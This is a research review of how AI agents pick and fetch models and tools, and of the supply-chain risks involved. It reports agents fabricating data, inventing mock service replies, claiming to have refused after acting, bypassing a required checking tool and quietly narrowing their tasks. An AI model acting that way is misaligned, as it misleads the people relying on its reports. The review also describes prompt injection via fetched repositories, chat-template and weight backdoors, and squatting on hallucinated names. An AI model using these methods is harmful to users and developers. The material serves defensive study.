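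Wiedmann and colleagues found the same behaviour on 150 questions from US medical licensing exams. All 180 runs used the specialist model, BioMistral-7B, and adopted its answers without correction. The best valid run scored 49%, compared with 94% for the language model alone and 42% for BioMistral. Both sets of questions are public, so the language models may have seen some of the answers in training. Their lead could be smaller on new questions, but it would have to shrink a great deal to justify using BioMistral.

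The study offers two possible explanations. The agents may assume that a specialist model is better than a general one, much as people defer to authority, or they may explore too little and never test their own answers. The agents' instructions suggest a third explanation. The instructions said to rely on authoritative sources "rather than guessing" and warned against reading large data files in full, so an agent following them might write a script to pass all the questions to a model instead of reading and answering them itself. However, the instructions also said that the installed models might not be relevant and that the agent could decline to use them.

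The answer-scoring tool from the earlier experiments let two of the language models see how badly AstroSage was doing. Average accuracy rose only from 70.7% to 72.5% for one and from 67.7% to 72.1% for the other, so not knowing AstroSage's accuracy can't be the whole explanation. However, the agents still didn't know how well they would do alone, and the first model usually called the scoring tool only once.

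Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. If agents defer to specialists, they should use AstroSage less when it has a neutral name and no description of its training. If they never consider their own answers, making them answer twenty practice questions and compare their score with AstroSage's should fix the problem. Rewriting the instructions would test the third explanation. Researchers could also show some agents the specialist as a search result and others the same model as an installed one, since installation may look like an endorsement. Until someone makes this comparison, we can't say which arrangement makes agents more likely to use a weak specialist.

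### Specialists that go out of date

AstroSage was probably a sensible addition to a catalogue when it was new, because its developers' 2025 paper presented it as matching GPT-4o in astronomy. The language model that controls the agent has since become much better at the same questions. Repeating the catalogue builder's original tests would not reveal this, because AstroSage has not changed and would get the same score.

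Removing all specialists would be a mistake, though. In Wiedmann and colleagues' test on heart recordings, the specialist ECGFounder classified 95.0% correctly, compared with 38.7% for the language model, which worked from plots of the same recordings. The language model alone was also nearly useless at estimating redshifts, recognising promoters and folding RNA. Using the installed specialist was right in four of the six tasks and badly wrong in the other two. In those two, the specialists were outdated language models that answered text questions, the kind of work at which general language models have improved most.

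Whenever the agent gets a new language model, its builder should compare each catalogue entry with the agent's own answers and remove entries that no longer help. This takes a set of labelled examples for each entry, which the builder may already have from the acceptance test. Hubs also contain outdated models, in larger numbers, and publishers have little reason to update a model card to say that general models now perform better. An agent that fetches models from a hub would have to make the comparison during the task.

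### Removing the tool an agent needs

Most tests of abstention offer tools in general rather than trained models. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard includes questions for which none of the offered functions is relevant, and a language model passes by calling none of them. EvalScope's *bfcl v4* lists 1,124 such questions among the 5,106 in the current version.

Tests with no suitable option expose models that score well on other tests because they almost never decline. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), a language model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the correct tool 90.0% of the time when there was one. But it almost never abstained, and it was right in only 24.7% of cases where no tool was relevant.

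A language model that always declined would pass all the irrelevance questions. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that an agent can complete the first but should abstain on the second. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it completes the first task and either declines the second or asks for clarification. Two of the eight kinds of task are especially relevant here, one in which a necessary tool has been removed and one in which a tool fails during the work.

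| Language model | Pairs correct, tool missing | Pairs correct, tool fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.1% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 62.3% |

Missing tools were the easiest of the eight kinds of impossible task, with an average score of 67% across 17 language models. In an older benchmark, ToolBeHonest, leading models recognised only 37% to 45% of unsolvable tasks. Agents seem to have improved since then, though the two tests differ too much for an exact comparison. The new test pairs each impossible task with a similar possible one. Whenever the two Claude models in the table completed the possible task, they also declined the one with the missing tool. Each kind has only 30 to 39 pairs and each model had one attempt, so small differences mean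 little.

Noticing a missing tool and responding properly to a broken one appear to be partly separate skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at noticing missing tools but below average at responding to broken ones. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures to abstain came after the agent had seen the warning in a tool's output. An agent that fetches models faces this kind of problem when a model won't load.

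The environments in AgentAbstain typically had 12 tools and never more than 29, so an agent could easily check the whole list. The results are therefore better evidence about small catalogues than about hubs.

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results on a larger set of tasks. The researchers ran three strong language models on existing benchmarks, identified the tools that every successful run had used, and removed them. This produced 1,036 tasks, and human reviewers agreed that 94.7% of a sample of 283 were now impossible. The researchers told each model to judge whether the task was feasible and to stop if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 carried on in 23.5% of cases, averaged over four benchmarks, and Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%. This rate fell with model size in the Qwen3.5 family but rose by 29.3% from the 70-billion to the 405-billion-parameter version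 of Llama 3.1.

Working alone, the language model Qwen3.5-122B continued with 57.8% of the impossible tasks instead of stopping. When it only planned and a second language model carried out the plan, the rate fell to 2.6% or 4.1%, depending on the second model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that planning makes the agent list the abilities it needs before it starts, which reveals that one is missing. The rate covers only impossible tasks, so it doesn't measure whether the pairs also stopped too often on possible ones.

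The agents often answered without the missing tool. Of 100 answers Cheng and colleagues checked by hand, 91 came from models that had called none of the required tools. The researchers suspect the models had memorised answers from public benchmarks. They also report how many impossible tasks each model "correctly completed" (223 for GPT-5.5). But each total equals the number of tasks on which the model carried on, so the totals probably count attempts rather than correct answers.

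An agent that lacks a tool doesn't always need to abstain, because another tool may do the same job. Some tasks in *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) require a tool that has been removed, which makes them impossible. In others, a tool is broken but a working replacement is available under a different name. A fetching agent has to distinguish between these situations when a search fails, since there may be no suitable model or the agent may only have used the wrong search terms.

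### Substitutes and invented results

An agent that gives a final answer after a failed tool call may have recovered or made a serious error. If a water-mapping model won't load and the agent uses a two-band formula instead, it has recovered, provided it names the formula in its answer. If it presents the formula's result as the model's, or invents a map, the answer may look just as good to the user. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by counting completed answers, so they have to check the answers against the log.

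*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested agents on research tasks that none could honestly complete. In three of the tasks, the data file contained no data. All seven language models generated synthetic data and wrote a report, and they differed only in whether they disclosed that the data was synthetic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows from a file that contained only column headings, then drew up a maintenance schedule for four machines that the file didn't mention.

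Six of the seven models also used mock calls to simulate the output of an unavailable service. When an agent running Qwen3.5 had no key for a required language-model service, it invented a reply, including a message identifier and usage statistics, and then reported its analysis as if the call had succeeded. None of these tests involved specialist weights that failed to load, but an agent could hide such a failure in the same way.

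When Yang and colleagues removed explicit pressure to complete the task from the instructions, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models generated synthetic data just as often. Changing the prompt may therefore make agents more open about substitutes without making them abstain.

Even a disclosed substitute can cause harm if nobody reads the disclosure. *GenoMAS* (2025) describes an agent that couldn't read the clinical data for a study of atherosclerosis. It randomly labelled 40% of the samples as coming from patients with the disease, and invented an age and sex for every sample. The agent did this for only two sets of patients and recorded it in a note both times, but anyone who used the table without the note would have analysed invented clinical data. *GenoMAS* recommends forbidding synthetic labels and marking the data as unavailable instead.

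Other substitutions are less blatant. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports that research agents, without permission, replaced required work with fewer experiments, easier comparisons or narrower goals. In AgentAbstain, Claude Opus 4.7 got around a required checking tool by using a different one. Liu and colleagues also found that in 17.8% of runs on all tasks that called for abstention, agents did nothing harmful but did not say they were declining. In another 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed to have refused. If an agent with a catalogue uses a farmland model to outline a lake, the user needs to know that, even if the result is good.

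### From closed collections to a live hub

A closed collection can be designed so that a search reports when an item is missing. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) tested this with documents instead of models. Their assistant, Munin, answers questions from a research group's papers, and its search tools can return an explicit "not found". They removed the paper containing the answer to each of a set of questions that Munin had previously answered correctly. With Qwen language models, Munin then abstained on about nine in ten of these questions, and with gpt-oss-20b on about eight in ten. A rule in the program's code made it abstain, after two attempts to do so through the prompt had failed.

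Fischer and colleagues had to turn off outside network access for this test because Munin might otherwise have found the answer elsewhere. On their ordinary questions, network access changed accuracy by 17 to 21 percentage points. Their results suggest a similar trade-off for access to models, since an agent with wider access may solve more tasks but find it harder to establish that no solution is available.

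None of these tests gives an agent a live hub on which no adequate model exists. Cheng and colleagues explain that their method, which makes a task impossible by removing a tool, would not work there because an agent with open access might find a replacement that the researchers never considered. A hub also changes daily, so a task that was impossible when the researchers designed the experiment may be possible by the time the agent attempts it.

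To build these tests, researchers could freeze a copy of part of a hub and run every plausible candidate on labelled data from each task. They would keep the tasks on which every model failed the acceptance test, and add matching tasks on which at least one passed, so that an agent couldn't score well by always declining to choose a model. Running so many models would take a lot of computing but would be feasible, since Kahana and colleagues tested more than 2,000 from Hugging Face. The agent would need some labelled examples of its own, because without them even a careful agent might have no way to tell that the top search result was inadequate.

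## Experiments on agents that invent repository names

An agent can fetch the wrong files even when a suitable model exists and the user has named it. People usually remember a project's short name, but its address on GitHub or Hugging Face also includes the owner's account name. If the user gives only the short name, the agent has to look up the owner or let the language model fill in a name from memory. If the model fills it in, the resulting address may not exist or may belong to someone else.

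In a hypothetical example, a researcher published a water-mapping model last month as t-okonjo/lakeseg. The language model was never given that address, so it generates northlakes-lab/lakeseg, which looks just as believable. If nobody owns that address, the hub returns an error and the agent can search for the right one. But anyone can register an unclaimed account name, and if a stranger has registered northlakes-lab and uploaded a repository called lakeseg, the download succeeds and the agent gets no error. The stranger's files may include harmful code that runs during loading. A garbled address would be less dangerous, because a person reading the log would notice it and other agents would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

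### New projects and old ones

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, measured how often language models name the wrong owner for a GitHub project. They gave six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the short names of 15 projects and asked each model 100 times per project for the command to download it. The models gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers for the ten projects created in 2025, and in 0.9% for the five created between 2013 and 2018.

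For 53 of the 60 pairings of a recent project with a language model, all 100 answers were wrong. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average error rate of 72.3% on recent projects. Of all answers about these projects, 27% named an owner's account that did not exist, so anyone could have registered it. Many others named a real account that had nothing to do with the project.

Spira and colleagues attribute the gap to training data, since a language model can't have learned the address of a project that appeared after its training ended. But the old projects were also much more famous. Each had over 180,000 stars (GitHub's version of likes), while none of the recent ones had more than about 51,000. The experiment can't separate age from fame, so language models might do just as badly on old but obscure projects. That would matter for agents that fetch models from a hub, since most models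 there are obscure.

### What coding assistants fetched

The language models in that experiment had no tools. Spira and colleagues also tested six coding assistants, most of which could have searched for the project's owner before downloading. They chose one trending project, registered a wrong address that language models often gave for it, and asked each assistant to download the project by its short name. They also tested whether the assistants would follow harmful instructions in the downloaded files, such as an instruction to run a script that collects passwords.

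| Assistant | Fetched the wrong repository | Also carried out the harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Cursor CLI | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Cline | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI (two versions) | 20 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Cursor (two language models) | 14 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| Copilot Chat | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

Overall, the assistants fetched the wrong repository in 89 of 160 trials (56%) and carried out the harmful instructions in 55 (34%). The rates for an average project are probably lower, because the researchers chose an address they knew language models often produced. Some assistants read the downloaded instructions without being asked, while others read them only after the user asked how to run the project.

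The same team tested agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that people publish for agents to install. An assistant called OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried to install each of 14 skills ten times. It found the right one in 13 of 140 trials. In the other 127, it chose a name that anyone could have registered. The researchers had selected skills whose names were likely to cause confusion, so the result isn't an estimate for skills in general. However, one of the 14 was the second most downloaded skill on the marketplace, and none of the four language models they tried on it installed the right version in any of 40 trials.

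### Little evidence from model hubs

Spira and colleagues list Hugging Face among the possible targets but did not test it. No study appears to have measured how often current agents invent a publisher's name on a model hub.

The closest experiment used much older language models. In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested language models on APIBench, their benchmark of commands for loading models from hubs. They counted a command as invented if it matched nothing in their database. Without a search tool, GPT-4 invented 37% of its commands for Torch Hub and 79% for TensorFlow Hub. When a search tool added the best-matching documentation to the prompt, these rates fell to 1% and 32%.

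GPT-4's rate for Hugging Face was also 37%, but Patil and colleagues checked only whether it had named the right domain, such as image classification, and not whether the address was right. They limited the check because their database covered only a small part of that hub. They did notice that language models often put arbitrary GitHub repository names into the command that loads a model from Hugging Face.

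*Secure or Suspect* (2025) studied a similar problem in packages for the programming language Go, many of which developers install directly from GitHub. It found that more than half of the GitHub addresses that language models wrote were invented.

Hugging Face addresses have the same two parts as GitHub addresses, so language models probably make similar mistakes with recent models there. The risk should be much lower for an agent that finds a model through the hub's search, because it can copy the address from the results. Researchers could measure how often these mistakes happen, without downloading anything, by asking agents for recent models by their short names and recording the addresses the agents request.

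### Invented package names

There is much more evidence about software packages. PyPI and npm, the main public registries for Python and JavaScript packages, mostly use one-part names, so a language model doesn't have to supply an owner, but it can still invent the whole name.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five leading language models. In a revision published in November 2026, Churilov checked the package names against the live registries and found that the share of invented package mentions ranged from 3.6% to 5.0% across the models. In the 2024 study that supplied the questions, the averages were 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

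These rates are far below 92.4%, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Most answers to ordinary programming questions presumably use well-known packages, whereas Spira's team deliberately asked about new projects. Churilov's models also answered without searching, so an agent that searches first might do better.

All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. An earlier version of the study reported 127 such names, but 26 of them came from correct code, because the name used to import a Python package can differ from the name used to install it.

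Churilov suggests that different models learn the same wrong names from shared training text. *HALoGEN* (2025) offers some support from older models. About 72% of the package names that one of these models invented appeared in training text. Some belonged to private modules inside a larger project, or to real packages that the registry lists under another name.

Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov studied, only 25 (1.1%) had been registered about six months later. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have reserved some of the names. The language models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had already removed as malware.

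Attackers do sometimes register names that language models invent. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports the same problem with web domains. Attackers registered some of these invented domains 18 to 51 days after Unit 42 identified them.

Churilov was able to test whether publishing invented names helps attackers because the list of names shared by all five models was public by mistake from 30 April to 7 November 2026. During that time, people registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% of each. In the main comparison, which used unpublished names of similar length and frequency, they registered none of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished ones.

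The study therefore found no detectable effect of publication, but it was so small that it could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10.5% or more. The open archive that held the list recorded only 20 downloads, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if many people read such a list.

### Local models and false names in the request

Small models that people can run on their own computers may make more of these mistakes. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 300 Python requests, about a third of them designed to provoke invented names. Their program flagged packages that were missing from PyPI or had suspicious listings there, and asked the model to try again. After the retry, 86 answers (28.7%) still contained a flagged package. The rate was zero for data-engineering requests and 73% for the most provocative group.

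A larger model from the same family, Llama 3.3 70B, fixed only 14 of the 85 failures. The two models often invented the same names, so a related model is a weak check. A model from another company might catch more errors, but not the 104 names in Churilov's study that all five models invented.

Raj and Sahu report that half of the flagged names were already on PyPI. Of these 90 flags, 54 concern six names, such as "pil" and "faiss", that programmers correctly use to import well-known packages. Many of the flags may therefore be false alarms of the kind that Churilov removed from the earlier list. If attackers owned the packages already on PyPI, checking that a name exists would miss half of the problem.

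In a small further test, ten of the requests named packages that Raj and Sahu had made up. The model used one of the false names exactly and refused six, suggesting real packages instead. In the other three cases it used similar names, one of which belongs to a real library.

A larger experiment had less encouraging results. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models requests that named nonexistent packages. The models wrote code based on the false name in 94% of npm cases and 63% of PyPI cases, and the five largest models still did so in 87% and 50%. There were only 12 npm requests, though all 17 models answered each one. When a request misspelled the name of a real package, the models handled it correctly 86% of the time, so they had more trouble with names that looked normal.

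A fetching agent can pick up an invented name from any text it reads. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes an npm package name that a language model invented and that spread to 237 GitHub repositories as people copied skill files containing it. Eriksen registered the name with an empty package in January 2026 and soon saw downloads.

### Searching, checking and closed lists

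Searching before fetching greatly reduces the error. Spira and colleagues examined 1,381 addresses that Cursor CLI produced for five recent projects using three language models. When the assistant had searched the web first, 93.4% of the addresses were correct, whereas 99.1% were wrong when it had not. The assistant decided when to search, so the comparison was not randomised. But if it had skipped the search when it could already give the right address, the addresses it gave without searching should have been more accurate.

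Operators can't rely on the agent to search, because small changes in wording affect whether it does. Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs when told to "clone" a project, but in 2% when asked to print the command for cloning it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 21% and 49%, respectively. Spira's team recommends building a required search into the agent's program, but did not test this.

Search also has limits. One of the five projects shared its name with another, and all three language models gave the wrong owner for it about half the time, even with wording that worked well for most other projects. Three of the skills in the OpenClaw experiment had Chinese documentation, and none appeared in the top ten results for an English request.

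The agent should therefore also check the owner, for example by comparing the address with the one in the project's research paper or on its official website. Checking only that the address exists gives no protection once a stranger has registered it. A tool that blocks only unregistered names would have the same weakness. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a system that aims to eliminate invented package names by monitoring a language model as it writes, but an invented name becomes a real one when an attacker registers it. None of these experiments measured how much an owner check helps by itself.

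Hubs could make such mistakes less dangerous by reserving the names that language models are likely to invent. ClawHub, the skill marketplace, told Spira's team that it was considering this. GitHub replied that creating repositories under unclaimed names is expected behaviour and that the risk comes from the agents.

An agent limited to a fixed catalogue never writes a repository address. It may still invent a catalogue entry, as small language models often did when given long lists of functions, but the call then fails instead of reaching a stranger's files. The catalogue's builder has to write the addresses, but can check each repository's owner by hand.

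If the builder gets an address wrong, however, every task that uses that entry gets the wrong model. Code editors have had this problem with recommended extensions. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cursor, Windsurf and other editors inherited Microsoft's list but used a different marketplace, where some of the extensions did not exist. According to Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk*, anyone could have registered the missing names, and the editors would have recommended the impostor's extension to users who had never searched for one. Unit 42 warns that a correct entry can also become unsafe if a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account and a stranger takes over the name, unless the builder has pinned the version or kept a local copy.

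## Laboratory studies of harmful code and hidden behaviour in model files

If an agent fetches a stranger's repository, or a trustworthy one that someone has tampered with, the harm depends on which part of the download is bad. Some parts can run commands on the user's machine, while others only change the model's answers. Several of the attacks take effect only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern or phrase the attacker chose.

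| Part of the download | When it does harm | Permission it needs | Could inspection reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | When the loader opens it | None, unless the loader restricts pickle | Often, because tools can list its instructions without running them |
| Remote code | During loading | A setting that allows it | Yes, if someone reads all the program files involved |
| Configuration file that exploits a loader flaw | During loading | None, even if the user has refused remote code | Only if the reader knows about the flaw |
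| Chat template | When a language model receives a request | None | Yes, it is readable text |
| Backdoored weights | When an input contains the trigger | None | Not by reading them, though special tests sometimes work |

### Code that runs during loading

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding saved objects, and the loader carries them out in order. One kind of instruction calls a function with arguments that the file supplies (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*). An attacker can use this instruction to run a system command.

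Other formats are safer, but researchers disagree about some of them. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) rated 15 formats and found no way to inject code through Safetensors, which holds only numbers, or through ONNX, which also describes the model's calculations. Casey and colleagues rated ONNX unsafe because an attacker can hide commands in the file's metadata. Those commands run only if a second program extracts and executes them. An agent could introduce such a program by copying a loading script from the model card.

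If the user or agent switches on a setting usually called `trust_remote_code`, the loader executes the repository's Python files with all the user's permissions. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) counted repositories with such files on five hosts and compared the hosts' safeguards as of October 2025.

| Host | Repositories with loading code | Checks on uploads | Warnings to users |
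|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 of 2,107,935 (1.7%) | Automated scans | On model pages and files |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 of 192,556 (3.2%) | No documented scans | None documented |
| ModelScope | 3,193 of 68,736 (4.6%) | No documented scans | After download |
| OpenMMLab | 16 of 16 | Maintainers review contributions | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 of 26 | No documented scans | Prompt before loading |

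None of the hosts fully isolates custom code while it runs. An agent that searches several hosts therefore can't assume that Hugging Face's safeguards apply everywhere. But avoiding remote code on the three large hosts would rule out fewer than 5% of their models.

Reading a model's code before loading it is also feasible, though a reviewer would still have to recognise a harmful line. Siddiq and colleagues traced which files could run during loading and found 67,009 in about 46,000 repositories, an average of roughly 1.5 per repository.

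A flaw in a model loader can let remote code run even when the user has refused it. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* describes such a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used model-loading library. A single field in a model's configuration file could make the library download and run code from another repository without a warning. New releases contained the flaw from 29 August 2025 until a corrected version came out on 4 March 2026. Pluto Security found it in versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines where the kernels package was also installed, but GCVE's *CVE-2026-4372*, a public vulnerability record, lists every version before 5.3.0.

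Version 5.2.0 had a second flaw, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026). When it loaded a LightGlue model, the model's configuration could override the user's refusal to run remote code.

Even a careful reader of the configuration file might have missed the first flaw, because the harmful code was in a different repository. Pinning the first repository would not have stopped the contents of the second from changing. A fixed catalogue reduces the exposure by limiting how many configuration files the loader reads. However, if a builder keeps an old loader for stability, its flaws remain.

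### Chat templates

A chat template is a small program that converts a conversation into the text format a language model expects. Language models specialised in medicine or astronomy usually have one, but a water-mapping model does not. The template runs on every request and can add instructions that the user never sees.

Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered the templates of 18 language models without changing their weights. When a question contained a certain polite phrase, the template added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Without the phrase, the altered template had almost no effect, so the models would have passed an ordinary acceptance test. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that also needs no retraining.

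Publishers often combine the template and weights in a single GGUF file, a format that Zhao and colleagues considered safe from code injection. The template attack is consistent with that assessment, because it changes the model's input without running any command on the user's machine. However, such a file can still carry harmful instructions.

The added logic took fewer than ten lines, in templates that can run to hundreds, and Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the altered files. Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing a downloaded template with the original publisher's version. This would reveal the change, but it would also flag many harmless ones, because organisations often adapt templates to their own needs.

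### How numbers can hide a backdoor

A file that contains only numbers gives the computer no commands to run, but the model still uses those numbers to calculate its answers. Suppose a toy water model gives each pixel this score and labels positive scores as water:

score = 2 × (green − infrared) − 50 × (strength of a rare checkerboard pattern)

A pixel with green 0.3 and infrared 0.1 normally scores 0.4, so the model labels it as water. If an attacker adds the pattern to the image at a strength of 0.02, the score falls to 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 and the model labels the pixel as land. On images without the pattern, the second term is zero and the model works normally. In a real model, the effect may be spread over millions of weights, none of which looks unusual by itself.

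*You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea of hiding behaviour in a model to a 2013 paper by Geigel, who put a triggered behaviour in a neural network's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes later work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models.

Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. This can overstate the backdoor's effect, because the chosen answer is sometimes correct. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, therefore also report a flip rate. Among inputs for which the chosen answer is wrong, this is the share where the model gives that answer only when the trigger is present. An older attack that tried to make a model label tissue images "no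 tumour" had a success rate of 57% but a flip rate of 2%.

### Whether fitting removes a backdoor

Fine-tuning sometimes erases a backdoor, because it changes the model's weights. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested whether it does so in language models for coding agents. A particular comment in a code file made the backdoored models issue a command to send a file of credentials to an attacker. Zhan and colleagues then trained the models on harmless programming work, first by fine-tuning on examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

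The ordinary backdoor worked in all 100 test cases before this training. The researchers also tested a version that the attacker had strengthened before release to help it survive fine-tuning. The table shows the attack success rates after each stage.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary: after fine-tuning | Ordinary: after reinforcement learning | Strengthened: after fine-tuning | Strengthened: after reinforcement learning |
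|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning greatly weakened the ordinary backdoor but did not remove it, and reinforcement learning made little further difference. Even 7% could be enough for an attacker who can place the comment in many files. The attacker could strengthen the backdoor knowing only the kind of work and the agent software, without the developer's training data.

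An acceptance test might also have caught the largest of these models by comparing its benchmark score with the original model's. The clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of tasks on SWE-bench Lite, a programming benchmark, while the one with the ordinary backdoor solved 6.7%. The 7-billion-parameter model could show no such loss because its clean version solved none of the tasks.

Two other experiments with language models had results between these extremes. The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) is triggered by the length of the input. It still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model sorted them with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a clean model. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a backdoor designed to persist worked 67% of the time after full fine-tuning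 on mathematics and programming.

Fine-tuning can also activate a dormant backdoor, as Jin and colleagues showed with image models. They simulated how a user might fine-tune a model, chose a trigger that would still work afterwards, trained the backdoor into the model, and then suppressed it before release. In one model, the trigger was designed to make the model label satellite scenes as parking lots. After they fine-tuned that model on clean satellite images, the attack success rate rose from 0.01% to 87%, and accuracy on ordinary images was 93%.

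The attack also worked when the user's satellite images came from a different dataset than the attacker's, with flip rates of 87%, 49% and 40% for three model designs. But the attacker had to anticipate the task well. A backdoor for recognising digits in street photographs had a flip rate of 45% on similar photographs and 0.04% after fine-tuning on handwritten digits. On a hub, an attacker can partly control this match, because a model advertised for satellite images will mostly attract users with satellite images.

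For the lake task, this means testing a fetched model before fitting it could reveal nothing wrong, even if the test images contained the trigger. Leaving the weights unchanged and training a small predictor on the model's outputs is not a reliable remedy either. An attack from 2019 worked 99% of the time when the user left part of the model unchanged, and failed completely when the user retrained all of it. Updating only a small share of the weights may not help. In a single run by Jin and colleagues that updated 2.5% of them, the attack still succeeded 55% of the time.

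An agent's fitting is also likely to be much lighter than the training in these experiments. Zhan and colleagues used 5,000 programming examples, while the agent in the lake task has 40 labelled patches. Light fitting would presumably remove less of an ordinary backdoor, though it might also fail to activate a dormant one. If agents fit models from a fixed catalogue, a dormant backdoor could likewise become active after the builder's tests, which are usually done before fitting.

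### Detecting hidden behaviour

Jin and colleagues tried several detectors on their dormant backdoors. DECREE flagged none of ten models, five tested before fine-tuning and five after. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the ten but identified the wrong target. Repairing the models without identifying the trigger was also unreliable. One method cut the attack success rate below 4%, but the rate rose to between 7% and 47% after further harmless fine-tuning. CLIP-Inspector flagged all five models of the one design it supports, and it reduced the attack success rate to about 2% while leaving accuracy at 95%. This suggests that detectors made for a particular model design can work well, but a hub contains many designs.

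Microsoft released a scanner that detects backdoors in language models. A backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that taught it the backdoor, so the scanner prompts it to repeat training text and searches the output for possible trigger phrases. It then checks whether each phrase changes the model's behaviour in ways typical of a backdoor. Microsoft reports good results with few false alarms, but cautions that the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

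Independent tests were less favourable. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran the released scanner on four models with trigger phrases, and it flagged two. It flagged none of 18 models without trigger phrases, which an attacker had trained to insert particular content whenever they performed a certain task, such as writing verse. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 randomly generated texts was related to it. Memorised text may therefore offer few clues when the trigger is a topic.

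Sun and colleagues propose comparing a suspect model with the model it was fine-tuned from and looking for content that only the suspect model keeps repeating. The method identified the affected task in 117 of 216 poisoned models and raised one false alarm among 17 clean ones. Many of the missed attacks were too weak to matter much. But the auditor needs the original model and a list of tasks that includes the affected one. A catalogue's builder could obtain both more easily than an agent fetching a model at run time.

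Reading a model's weights may eventually help reveal hidden behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports recovering trigger words from the weights of small language models, using a rule fixed before the final tests. The models included GPT-2-medium and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which are tiny by current standards.

False alarms are a further problem. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) recognised all three backdoored models in a small test but rated all five clean ones as suspicious. *TokenScanner* (2026) examines add-ons for image generators and reports detecting 96.55% of the backdoored ones, with false alarms on 10.95% of the clean ones. If one model in 1,000 is backdoored, as in the earlier calculations, a detector with those rates would raise about 113 false alarms for every backdoor it found. A builder with 20 models would investigate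 about two false alarms, while an agent that rejected every flagged model would lose about a tenth of its candidates.

### What an agent adds to the risk

Human users face all of these attacks too, but some may be more likely to succeed against an agent because it acts quickly, reads text from strangers and often has access to accounts.

When a model won't load without remote code, an agent can clear the error by changing one setting, and it has a reason to do so if its instructions emphasise finishing the task. No study appears to have measured how often agents grant this permission, or whether they read the code first. The available evidence is about people. Siddiq and colleagues examined about 600 online developer discussions and found that some developers thought the setting only allowed the loader to read descriptive data, while others confused it with pinning. Some who understood the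 risk edited the files by hand to avoid the setting. Researchers could test agents by publishing a model whose remote code only records that it ran, then counting how many agents run it and how many inspect it first.

An agent may also follow harmful instructions in a model card, for example to install a package or run a setup script. There also seem to be no measurements of this with model cards. The closest evidence is an experiment by Spira and colleagues, in which coding assistants that had fetched the wrong GitHub repository carried out harmful instructions from its files 62% of the time. A model card is a similar kind of text, but an agent might read it only to compare models and treat its instructions differently.

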